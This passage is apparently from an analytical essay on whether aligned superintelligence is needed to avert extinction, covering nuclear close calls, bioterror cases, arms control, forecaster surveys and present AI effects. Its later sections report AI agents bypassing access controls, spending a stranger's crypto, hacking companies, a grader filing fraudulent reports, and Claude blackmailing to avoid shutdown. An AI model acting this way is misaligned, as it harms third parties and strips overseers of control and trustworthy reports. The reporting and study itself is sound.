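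Unal (2022) acknowledges much debate over which historical cases were close calls with nuclear war. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, describe conflicting accounts of the Soviet submarine B-59. In some, the captain ordered his crew to ready the torpedo and Arkhipov refused to allow the launch. In others, Arkhipov helped calm the captain, but the submarine was never close to firing. Baum and colleagues compiled 60 incidents, including the Second World War, but declined to estimate a probability from them because that would require judging how close each one came.

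The record still puts some limits on the risk. If each of the 13 incidents that Lewis and colleagues describe had had a 50 per cent chance of becoming a nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war would have been one in 8,000, so they can't all have been that close. If each had a 5 per cent chance, the chance of avoiding war would have been 51 per cent. That would mean an average risk of about 0.8 per cent a year since 1945, which is also consistent with eighty years without nuclear war. Baum and colleagues list 59 incidents besides the Second World War, and an average risk of much more than 5 per cent for each of those would be hard to believe.

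These limits assume that the lists are reasonably complete. Bennett warns that known close calls are a biased sample because governments keep so much secret, though he thinks a fuller list could help set a lower bound on the danger. That would also require estimating how dangerous each incident was, since even a hundred false alarms that any competent officer would have dismissed indicate very little danger.

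The near misses support the institutions premise in one respect. Yudkowsky doubted that human institutions had ever shown near-perfect competence, and a military that loaded a training tape into its warning system fell short of that standard. But the remedies that Lewis and colleagues propose don't require a superintelligence. They want leaders to have more time to decide, more people to take part in decisions, and armed forces to avoid large exercises when tension is high. Nobody knows how much these changes would lower the rate.

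### How far disasters fall short of extinction

To cause human extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill almost everyone, in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or have children. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) adds that people would have to fail to learn about the threat and respond to it in time.

No past disaster has come close to causing human extinction. The Black Death of the fourteenth century probably killed enough people to meet Bostrom's 15 per cent threshold for devastation. Europe lost perhaps a third to a half of its people, but its population recovered within about two centuries. Bostrom knows of no civilization destroyed by its own inventions, though Europeans destroyed several civilizations elsewhere with their ships and weapons.

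A collapse of the interdependent systems Manheim worries about could kill a larger share of the population than the plague did, but it seems unlikely to kill every farmer and fisherman.

### People who wanted mass death

Governments with nuclear weapons generally want to survive. The argument that an aligned superintelligence is needed to prevent extinction from engineered germs assumes that some people would kill on an enormous scale even at the risk of their own survival. The best-known example is the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo.

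As Nielsen recounts, the sect began in 1987 and had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, many of them educated people in their twenties and thirties and some with scientific expertise. Its leaders predicted that a nuclear war would start in 1997 and kill most of humanity but spare a chosen group of the sect's members. After they failed to win political power in 1990, they set out to cause the apocalypse. They worked on missiles and on chemical and biological weapons, and bought a sheep station in Australia to prospect for uranium, all without most members' knowledge.

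Nielsen calls Aum Shinrikyo's chemical and biological programmes "especially successful", and cites the historian Charles Townshend's statement that police found enough sarin, a nerve gas, to kill over four million people. But that figure assumes every dose reaches a victim. When members attacked the Tokyo subway in March 1995, they punctured plastic bags of impure sarin with umbrella tips, injuring thousands of people and killing at least 13. The group's germ weapons failed completely. In 1993 members sprayed anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo, but the strain was a harmless one that vets use as a vaccine, and as far as anyone knows it killed nobody.

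Aum had money and scientists and spent years trying, but it came nowhere near its goal. The police also did badly. After the sect killed several people with sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, investigators at first suspected a local man who had called for help, and nine months later the sect was still free to attack Tokyo. If the weapon had been an effective contagious germ, catching the sect after its first attack would have been too late.

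Other cases show a similar gap between wanting to cause mass death and being able to. In Chicago in 1972, two college students planned to kill most of humanity with germs and repopulate the Earth with a chosen few. They had grown typhoid bacteria when some of their recruits went to the police. The person who posted anthrax to American journalists and senators in 2001 was far more skilled, and the FBI concluded that he was an army scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines. He killed five people, but some of his letters advised the reader to take penicillin, which suggests he wasn't trying to kill as many people as possible.

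Known plots allow only a rough check on Bostrom's guess that more than one person in a million would like to destroy civilization, because most such people never get as far as a plot. His guess implies at least 6,000 such people at any one time over the past fifty years, or at least 300,000 person-years in total. Even if there were ten serious attempts in that period, and there may have been fewer, that is at most one for every 30,000 person-years.

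Either Bostrom's guess is too high, or nearly all of these people lack the means, or they lack the persistence to try. Which explanation is right matters a great deal for the persistence premise. If they lack only the means, cheap biotechnology could turn thousands of them into attackers, and Nielsen fears that AI will increase the supply of "apocalyptic competence". If most of them would never try even with better tools, those tools would add much less danger. Ćirković also warns against treating these people as a fixed group. Its membership keeps changing, like that of the richest 1 per cent, so a count from the 1990s may be a poor guide to the 2040s.

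### Control without a singleton

Past attempts to control dangerous technologies are a test of the institutions premise, and they have had very mixed results.

In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within a decade or so. Today nine countries have them, and Bostrom attributes this partly to treaties and other efforts against proliferation. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, most of the world's governments have promised not to build nuclear weapons and agreed to let inspectors visit their nuclear sites. Some of them would never have built any anyway, and American protection gave allies such as Japan and West Germany less reason to want their own.

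Nuclear weapons have also been easier to control because the plants that make bomb material are large, expensive and difficult to hide. Even so, India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The world has so far survived these four failures, but it could not survive four failures to control a germ that kills everyone. A laboratory for making germs is also much smaller than a uranium plant.

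The Montreal Protocol of 1987 was more successful. Governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and production of the main ones has almost stopped. Fairly few companies made these chemicals, and they could sell substitutes instead. Rich countries helped poorer ones pay for the change. Scientists could also detect cheating by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that one banned gas, CFC-11, was declining more slowly than expected, and later traced much of the new pollution to eastern China. Emissions then fell again.

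Little of this applies to a hidden weapon. Nobody wanted to damage the ozone layer for its own sake, and violators had to release large amounts of gas for years to do much harm. Someone planning an attack with a pathogen needs to release it only once, and air sampling on a mountain would not detect the preparations.

The Biological Weapons Convention is the closest and most discouraging precedent. It took effect in 1975 and bans the development and stockpiling of germ weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme, employing tens of thousands of people under the cover of a civilian organization called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia did not acknowledge the programme until 1992. Since a government could hide a programme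 that large for so long, a few people working in a rented laboratory could presumably avoid detection too.

Still, the Soviet case shows only that a ban without inspections can fail. Negotiators spent years on an inspection system, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, partly because it thought inspectors would miss violations while exposing companies' secrets. That objection may be right, since the same equipment can make vaccines and weapons. But it doesn't show that only a singleton could enforce a ban, because governments have never tried a biological weapons ban with inspections.

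Scientists have recently tried to prevent the creation of mirror life. Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and all known organisms use the same handedness. A mirror bacterium would have these molecules reversed. Some scientists think immune systems would fail to recognize it, so it could spread unchecked and kill people, animals and plants across much of the world. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had been working towards mirror life, warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create such bacteria unless new evidence showed them to be safe. Several gave up their own work on mirror life. Researchers met in Paris in June 2025 to discuss how to prevent its creation and which related research should continue.

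This is impressive, and nearly the opposite of Bostrom's story about Szilard, in which explaining the danger spreads it. The scientists could speak openly because their warning didn't explain how to make a mirror bacterium, and they thought even skilled laboratories were at least a decade from making one. Nobody was selling one, no army was known to want one, and the few people able to build one had good reason to fear it. Deciding where to stop is hard, because mirror-image molecules could make useful drugs that last longer in the body, and better ways of making them would also bring a mirror cell closer.

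Nielsen doubts that institutions will always adapt in time, but scientists noticed the danger of mirror life early. A voluntary agreement among specialists will protect people less if the work becomes cheap enough for outsiders. Governments could still control the supply of mirror-image ingredients, which are scarce in nature and which anyone would need to build a mirror cell, though not to modify an ordinary virus.

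## What forecasters estimate

The historical record isn't enough to determine the background extinction rate, so researchers have also asked people for their best guesses. Some asked about extinction, others about existential catastrophe or disasters that kill a tenth of humanity, and commentators sometimes compare the answers as if the questions were the same.

*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported an informal poll of attendees at an Oxford conference on such risks. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction before 2100 was 19 per cent. For single causes, the medians were 5 per cent each for superintelligent AI and nanotechnology weapons, 4 per cent for all wars together, 2 per cent for an engineered pandemic and 1 per cent for nuclear war. The attendees were presumably more worried about catastrophes than most people, and Sandberg and Bostrom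 left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero.

The same people estimated the chance of at least a billion deaths from each cause. For nuclear war the median was 10 per cent, ten times their median for extinction. For AI both medians were 5 per cent, which suggests they thought an AI that killed a billion people would almost certainly kill everyone.

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. His total includes one in 10 for unaligned AI, one in 30 for engineered pandemics, and one in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. Existential catastrophe covers outcomes other than extinction, so his estimate for extinction alone would be lower. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* still compares his one in six directly with other people's estimates of extinction. *Some thoughts on Toby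 Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that the numbers are meant to show only the right order of magnitude.

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, Ord gave no new risk estimates because none had changed much. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, since the worst emissions path now looked unlikely, and that nuclear risk had risen with the war in Ukraine and the approaching end of the last arms treaty between the United States and Russia. He added that scientists know of no way a war with today's arsenals could cause extinction, but that the arsenals will probably grow. He saw some changes that raised the risks from pandemics and AI and others that lowered them. In a later interview, The Generalist's *Existential risk and the future of humanity*, he still put the total risk at roughly one in six.

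### The extinction tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much more thorough exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. Mandel (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, reports that 89 superforecasters, 32 AI experts and 48 experts on other existential risks took part. Superforecasters are people with excellent records in forecasting contests, mostly on political and economic questions about events within the next two years.

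Participants made their own forecasts, discussed them in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their numbers. Nobody can reward a forecaster in 2100 for being right about extinction, so the organizers rewarded good explanations and accurate predictions of what other participants would say. They counted a fall in the population to below 5,000 as extinction, and the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years as a catastrophe. These were the median forecasts for 2100:

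| Cause | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts on that cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Any cause | 9% | 1% | 6% (all experts) |

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI was about five times as likely to kill everyone. Astral Codex Ten suggests that this may be because an AI could deliberately hunt down survivors. According to a breakdown of the results by Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, some participants doubted that an AI would do this, arguing that millions of people live in very remote places and that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them.

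The superforecasters' medians for separate causes, including natural ones, add up to less than half of their 1 per cent total. The rest could be dangers nobody has thought of yet, like Bostrom's black balls. The gap could also be a statistical artefact, because medians from separate questions don't have to add up to the median for the total.

The superforecasters' low figure for AI partly reflected doubt that powerful AI would arrive. After the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 13 per cent chance that by 2070 AI would be able to replace human labour fully or transform the world as profoundly. When the organizers told participants to assume that it would, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the AI experts' from 2 to 6 per cent. However, the follow-up question did not name a cause of extinction. If superforecasters counted every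 cause, 1 per cent is no higher than their original estimate for all causes combined.

### Forecasts from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers a survey from May and June 2026, contains the newest forecasts that separate AI from other dangers. The forecasts are for catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years, not for extinction. If AI progress is slow and AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, the median expert expects a 2 per cent chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100. If progress is rapid and AI in 2030 matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work, the median expert expects a 10 per cent chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 and a 15 per cent chance of one from any cause. The median expert attributes about two thirds of the total risk to AI in the rapid scenario and about 30 per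 cent in the slow one.

These answers allow a rough test of whether experts expect advanced AI to protect people from other dangers. In the rapid scenario, about 5 of the 15 percentage points come from causes other than AI. In the slow scenario, if the 2 per cent risk from AI is 30 per cent of the total, the total is nearly 7 per cent, and other causes again account for about 5 points. Experts who thought that advanced AI would end the danger from germs and nuclear weapons should have given a much lower figure for other causes in the rapid scenario. The calculation is crude because it combines medians from different questions. The scenarios also don't specify whether the AI is aligned, so the benefits of an aligned AI could be cancelling out the harm from a misaligned one.

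Other recent surveys cover only AI. In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median estimate was 5 per cent and their mean was 16.2 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers ranged from zero to 70 per cent. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the same question to 241 AI models. Their median answer was 10 per cent, and their answers varied much less than the researchers' did. Kauk acknowledges that these answers probably repeat what people have written, including earlier surveys, so they are weak evidence about the risk.

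Estimates depend at least as much on who answers as on what they know. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an average of 50.5 per cent for nearly the same question, among people who had chosen to attend an event at Harvard.

### What is left without AI

AI makes up about a quarter of the extinction risk in the 2008 poll, 38 per cent of the superforecasters' total and half of the tournament experts'. It makes up 60 per cent of Ord's existential risk, and two thirds of the risk of catastrophe in the 2026 survey if progress is rapid. If the higher shares are right, not building superintelligence would remove most of the danger, provided governments could enforce the decision. Some of the AI risk would still remain, because a system well short of superintelligence could help someone design a germ. The 2026 experts gave a 50 per cent chance that the United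 States, Britain or the European Union would block an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. Blocking a release is much easier than stopping every company in the world from building superintelligence.

Subtracting AI from each total and spreading the rest evenly over the years gives these background rates:

| Estimate without AI | What it measures | Yearly rate | Chance of avoiding it for 1,000 years |
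|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference, 2008 | Extinction | 1 in 610 | 19% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 1 in 1,450 | 50% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Extinction | 1 in 2,600 | 68% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 1 in 12,500 | 92% |
| Superforecasters, named causes only | Extinction | 1 in 86,000 | 99% |

If research removes a tenth of the remaining launch risk each year, Binder's formula would justify a launch risk of 1.6 per cent for the first row and only 0.08 per cent for the fourth.

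The last column assumes that the rates never change. Forecasts that stop at 2100 can't show whether the rates will change after that, so they are little help in assessing the persistence premise. Thorstad's doubts about a time of perils apply as much to a low rate as to a high one. But if the superforecasters are right, humanity has many centuries to find a way other than aligned superintelligence to lower the rate.

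Forecasters also disagree about which danger comes second to AI. Ord thinks engineered pandemics are about 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction. Air filters and vaccines would therefore remove much of the non-AI risk in Ord's estimates, but hardly any of it in the superforecasters' estimates.

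Some people think even the superforecasters' figures are far too high. One critic calls the risk of extinction without transformative AI "astronomically low", and puts the yearly chance of extinction at about six in a trillion from nuclear war and four in a quadrillion from terrorist attacks. If this is right, an aligned superintelligence isn't needed to prevent extinction from technologies other than AI over any period people could sensibly plan for.

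But estimates this small require extraordinary confidence in the method behind them. Suppose there is one chance in a million that the nuclear calculation is badly wrong and that the true rate is one in 100,000 a year. That possibility alone adds ten in a trillion to the annual risk, more than the original estimate. The critic's list also has no separate entry for engineered pandemics, which Ord considers the largest danger after AI. The critic may well be right that extinction is very unlikely, but nobody knows enough to put it at a few in a trillion.

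### Why the numbers are weak

Forecasters usually earn trust by being right many times, which is impossible with extinction. The tournament's organizers hoped that accuracy on short-term questions would show whose long-term forecasts to believe. By September 2025 they could check 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that accuracy had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall, and individual members of neither group beat a simple forecast of no change.

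Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance of happening by then, and experts 8.6 per cent. This is a reason to distrust the superforecasters' low figure for AI risk, but a much weaker reason to distrust their figures for nuclear war and pathogens.

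Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that months of argument between the two groups did not materially change either side's views, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. They suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, since nobody would soon prove them wrong.

The experts may also have been an unusual sample. In a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, commenters noted that 51 per cent of experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of superforecasters. About 42 per cent of the experts, compared with 9 per cent of superforecasters, had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which existential risk is a major concern.

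Participants who best predicted other people's answers gave lower estimates of risk, which may be a reason to trust the lower numbers. But the superforecasters outscored the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters are a fairly small community and have often discussed forecasts together, so they may already know one another's opinions.

The wording of a question can change the answer more than any of this. When the organizers asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of about a million. One commenter suspected that the accompanying examples of very unlikely events caused more of the drop than the odds format did. An employee of the institute thought that experts and superforecasters would be less susceptible, but nobody had tested this. If the effect on them were a thousandth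 as large, their estimates would still fall by a factor of a thousand, which is more than the gap between the two groups.

Asking about each cause separately can also produce totals above 100 per cent. In July 2023, users of the forecasting site Metaculus estimated the chance that a global catastrophe, if one happened, would be due to each of several causes. Mandel lists 41 per cent for AI, 33 for nuclear war, 27 for biotechnology, 5 for climate change and 3 for nanotechnology, which add up to 109 per cent. Different people answered each question, and some may have thought a disaster could have two causes. Even so, subtracting one of these estimates from another can't give a precise background rate.

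### A question worth asking

The necessity claim depends on the chance of human extinction if nobody ever builds superintelligence, and few forecasters have estimated this directly. Most forecasts of extinction from causes other than AI are based on the future the forecaster expects, which may include superintelligence. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2040 might give germs little chance of causing extinction after that, because a misaligned AI will already have killed everyone or an aligned one will be keeping people safe. The superforecasters' figures come closest to the risk without superintelligence, since most superforecasters did not expect AGI by 2070. The slow scenario in the 2026 survey is less suitable than it looks, because AI that is only an assistant in 2030 could still become superintelligent by 2050.

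Supposing that a worldwide ban succeeds would also bias forecasters' answers, because a world that could enforce such a ban for centuries would have unusually good institutions, which would probably also be good at preventing plagues and nuclear wars. It would be better for forecasters to suppose that superintelligence turns out to be impossible, and estimate the chance that human actions reduce the population to below 5,000 by 2100, 2200 and 3000. Comparing the three estimates would show whether they expect the yearly risk to fall. Half of the forecasters should answer in odds and half in percentages. In a second question, they could suppose that a superintelligence aligned with a named government or group appears in 2040, and estimate the chance of extinction by the same dates.

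## What present AI systems show

Forecasters in 2022 had to guess how AI would change the other dangers to humanity, but researchers have since begun to measure its effects. The persistence premise is most plausible if technology keeps enabling more people to cause mass harm. A common fear is that a chatbot could guide an amateur through making a deadly germ.

### Coaching amateurs in biology

By early 2025, chatbots seemed able to supply the knowledge needed for laboratory work in virology. According to a post from METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But laboratory work also requires practical skill, which a quiz doesn't measure.

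From June to August 2025, the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus. It randomly assigned about half of them to use the internet and the best chatbots of the time, and the rest to use only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6 per cent) in the other group.

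So few participants finished that the trial could easily have missed a large effect. The result is compatible with AI nearly tripling the completion rate or cutting it by three quarters. The smaller measures suggest that AI helped a little. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that the AI group did better on 16 of these 17 measures, though the advantage was not statistically significant. If AI made no difference and the measures were independent, the AI group would lead on at least 16 only about once in 7,000 trials. But the same people did all the tasks, so a few talented novices could account for much of the lead.

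One of the trial's authors blamed chatbots that "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The research groups SecureBio and RAND later read the participants' conversations with the chatbots and also found a lot of bad advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. This is a reason to expect the result to go out of date. If the novices failed partly because of wrong answers, and not only because they were clumsy, newer models could help them considerably more. The models in the trial are already about a year and a half old.

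AI makes a much bigger difference when the whole task is done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Hindustan Times reports that on one test of 322 virology questions, leading experts averaged 22 per cent, novices with AI averaged 28 per cent, and the latest models working alone averaged 55 to 61 per cent. The novices may have made the AI's answers worse because they couldn't tell which ones to trust, although the models working alone may also have been newer.

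Experts would be better than novices at spotting an AI system's wrong answers, and they already know how to work in a laboratory. They are also more likely to make a germ that could kill everyone, since nobody is known to have made one and doing so would probably take original research. A trial of novices therefore leaves out the people who matter most to the risk of extinction.

The Stanford biologist Drew Endy thinks chatbots have had a "relatively limited" effect on biological risk so far, according to Enikos' Greek account of *New York Times* reporting. He thinks models designed specifically for biological research could change this. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that scientists at Stanford and the Arc Institute have used such models to design complete virus genomes, and that 16 of the designs worked. Those viruses infect bacteria, not people. But if such models improve,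 they could make each of the 180,000 capable people in Sotos's estimate more dangerous, even if chatbots never add many people to that number.

Enikos also says that Anthropic blocked pathogen-related requests that seemed to come from foreign state laboratories. Governments generally want to survive, so these requests are better evidence of a possible biological arms race than of a growing apocalyptic residual.

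### Hacking gets easier

Hackers do nearly all their work on computers, so AI can do much more of it for them. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that attacks using autonomous AI tools had increased noticeably since September. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, these tools can find in minutes a weakness that might have gone unnoticed for years. They look for systems exposed to the internet and try lists of weak passwords. Neither method is new, and the centre said that AI has made basic security practices more important.

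Some criminals now have more victims than they can handle. TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'* reports that when an American company tried to give in to its attackers' demands, they told it to wait patiently until they had capacity.

AI has clearly made one kind of harm, cyberattacks, easier to cause. The centre expects AI mostly to scale up known techniques rather than find new flaws, but that may not last. Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* reports that researchers using AI had recently found two critical flaws in a programming language behind 70 per cent of the world's websites, and that governments and companies had to hurry to fix them.

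An attack on a power grid or a hospital can kill people, and the centre expects AI attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. But to threaten the whole species, hackers would probably have to get control of something much more lethal, such as nuclear weapons or a laboratory that makes germs.

### Patching computers and protecting bodies

Defenders can use the same AI. Programmers often look for bugs by running a program on huge numbers of inputs to see whether it crashes, but they can't try every possible input. A mathematical proof can cover all of them. Such proofs used to take experts years, which made them impractical for most software. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic describes how it and a partner, Theorem, had its AI, Claude, write proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries (code that other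 programs reuse).

Claude first turned existing tests into exact mathematical statements. It then proved that the code would not crash under stated conditions, and a separate program checked the proofs, according to RBC-Ukraine. It also found bugs that ordinary testing had missed for years. One appeared only when an image decoder received about 64 megabytes of data. Claude repaired bugs it found and wrote new proofs for the repaired code.

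Proofs like these could protect a program even from a superintelligence, because if no input can crash the program, no attacker can find one. But each proof covers only certain properties and depends on its assumptions. These proofs apply to fairly simple programs for one family of chips, running in a model of the Linux operating system. They also would not have stopped most of the attacks the British centre saw, because guessing a password doesn't require a bug.

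Leading AI companies, security firms and banks said in a September 2026 open letter that they had a "limited window", perhaps only months, to strengthen computer defences, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. Some signatories sell those defences, but the urgency is reasonable because attackers can use AI to find the same bugs as defenders.

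Software repairs at least spread quickly. Millions of computers can download a fix the day engineers finish it. Engineers can test it on copies first, and they can usually undo it if something goes wrong. A vaccine takes much longer. Researchers have to give it to volunteers and wait to see whether it protects them, factories have to make every dose, and nurses have to inject people one at a time. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine about two days after scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, so an AI that designed it instantly would have saved only about two days. American regulators did not authorize the vaccine until that December.

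Protecting computers can be slow too, because many organizations run old software for years. Rushing updates can also cause failures. TechRadar attributes a series of outages in November, which affected banks and American air traffic control, to updates that organizations rushed out to stay ahead of AI attacks.

Governments and companies are trying to speed up protection against disease. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to detect outbreaks earlier and develop vaccines and treatments faster. The lab has £100 million from the government and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. A startup called Radical Numerics says its model can recognize both natural and AI-designed pathogens without an internet connection. The United States has new rules on ordering synthetic DNA. RAND argues that no single safeguard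 will be enough and recommends layering several, including restricting access to AI tools and screening the materials an attacker would need.

It is too early to know how much time the new laboratory will save. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers biological weapons the greatest concern partly because they are hard to defend against, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). The assumption that attackers have the advantage over defenders therefore looks more plausible for biological attacks than for cyberattacks, but none of these defences requires a superintelligence.

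### Agents that break the rules

Companies can't yet reliably align systems much weaker than a superintelligence. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In one, a government website refused an agent's request, so the agent bypassed the access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. It had repeatedly questioned in its written reasoning whether this was ethical. Another agent found a cryptocurrency wallet online, reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned", and spent money from it to finish a task.

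In the best-known incident, which OpenAI disclosed in July, its models hacked Hugging Face, an AI company. Martin (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* that OpenAI did not notice the hack until Hugging Face told it weeks later. Also in July, Anthropic said its models had hacked three organizations during testing.

Most of these agents seem to have been trying too hard to finish a job, with no sign that they meant to hurt anyone. The same tendency would still be dangerous in a system meant to prevent human extinction, which could use that goal to justify almost any intrusion. OpenAI also took months to discover many of the cases, and a misaligned superintelligence might do serious harm in less time.

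The cases don't show how often agents misbehave, and OpenAI warns against reading them that way, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. Companies run their agents on an enormous number of tasks. None of the six cases OpenAI published in September had significant consequences, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026). But OpenAI can publish only the cases it has noticed, so the true number could be much higher.

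Companies increasingly use one AI to check another, but the checking AI can also fail or misbehave. The AI that graded the hospital-data task did not consistently mark the behaviour as wrong. In October, another of OpenAI's AI graders tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio thinks training may have taught OpenAI's agents to cheat, because graders reward the cheating they miss. Checking the training data can fail too. In a deliberately one-sided test, *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that data which passed a safety monitor could still make a small research model misaligned.

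### Repairs that work, so far

Researchers have had success correcting faults they know about. In tests in 2025, Claude Opus 4 read the emails of a fictional company and learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to switch it off. Palat reports in *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* that the model resorted to blackmail in up to 96 per cent of such scenarios. Anthropic says its newer models no longer do this. Training on examples of good behaviour was not enough, and teaching the model why the bad behaviour was wrong worked better.

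*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, probably provides the best evidence that alignment methods work. In this study, AI agents invented ways to train 10 known faults, including deception and flattery, out of models. The best methods greatly reduced the faults with little loss of general ability. The improvement carried over to larger models and to tests the agents had not used, so the models had learned more than how to pass particular tests. But Anthropic cautions that such tests are only a stand-in for real-world misbehaviour, and that nobody checked whether the improvement survives extensive further training on other tasks.

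New faults also keep appearing. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, describes four more in leading models, including sabotaging code and helping with fraud.

Yudkowsky's main worry is that good behaviour in safe conditions won't carry over to dangerous ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a relevant experiment in which Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on tasks that rewarded cheating. The model learned to cheat on graded tasks but still refused to help an ordinary user plan a terrorist attack. It would help if the researchers told it that a grader would score its answer. The bad training did not ruin everything else the model had learned, which is encouraging. But the result also means that a model can behave well in every test of one kind and still behave badly when the situation looks different.

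Even perfect test results would not rule out many failures in use. If a model passes 1,000 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a guardian that made a million decisions a year would get 3,000 of them wrong. To show that it fails less than once in a million decisions, researchers would need about three million tests without a failure, and the tests would have to resemble the decisions it would face.

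Some failures of present AI systems are hard to notice. The researcher Owain Evans found that Claude gave a lower probability that the AI investment bubble would burst if the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, which makes Claude, but not if the user mentioned OpenAI or Google. The bias is small, but a hidden preference of this kind in a superintelligence meant to protect humanity would be a serious problem for everyone outside the company that built it. Qureshi, who interviewed Evans, reports that he considers today's alignment impressive but nowhere near reliable enough for AGI.

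Christiano hopes that experiments on weaker systems will teach researchers how to align stronger ones, and the results of Chen and colleagues support him to some extent. But a larger model is still not a superintelligence, which might recognize every test and produce plans that nobody could evaluate. People can usually check what present models have done, at least afterwards. The misbehaviour is equally weak evidence that AI would cause extinction. If an agent takes money from a stranger's wallet, that shows it will break rules, but it doesn't show that a later version would or could kill eight billion people.

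### Less time to get it right

AI is also improving faster. After studying Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks, METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on a combined index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since then (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power is not the reason. It guesses that about 80 per cent of the speed-up comes from using AI in the research, mostly as an assistant to human researchers.

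The estimate is uncertain. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Outsiders can't check the conclusion properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a later METR study of public models, reports that measurement is also getting harder.

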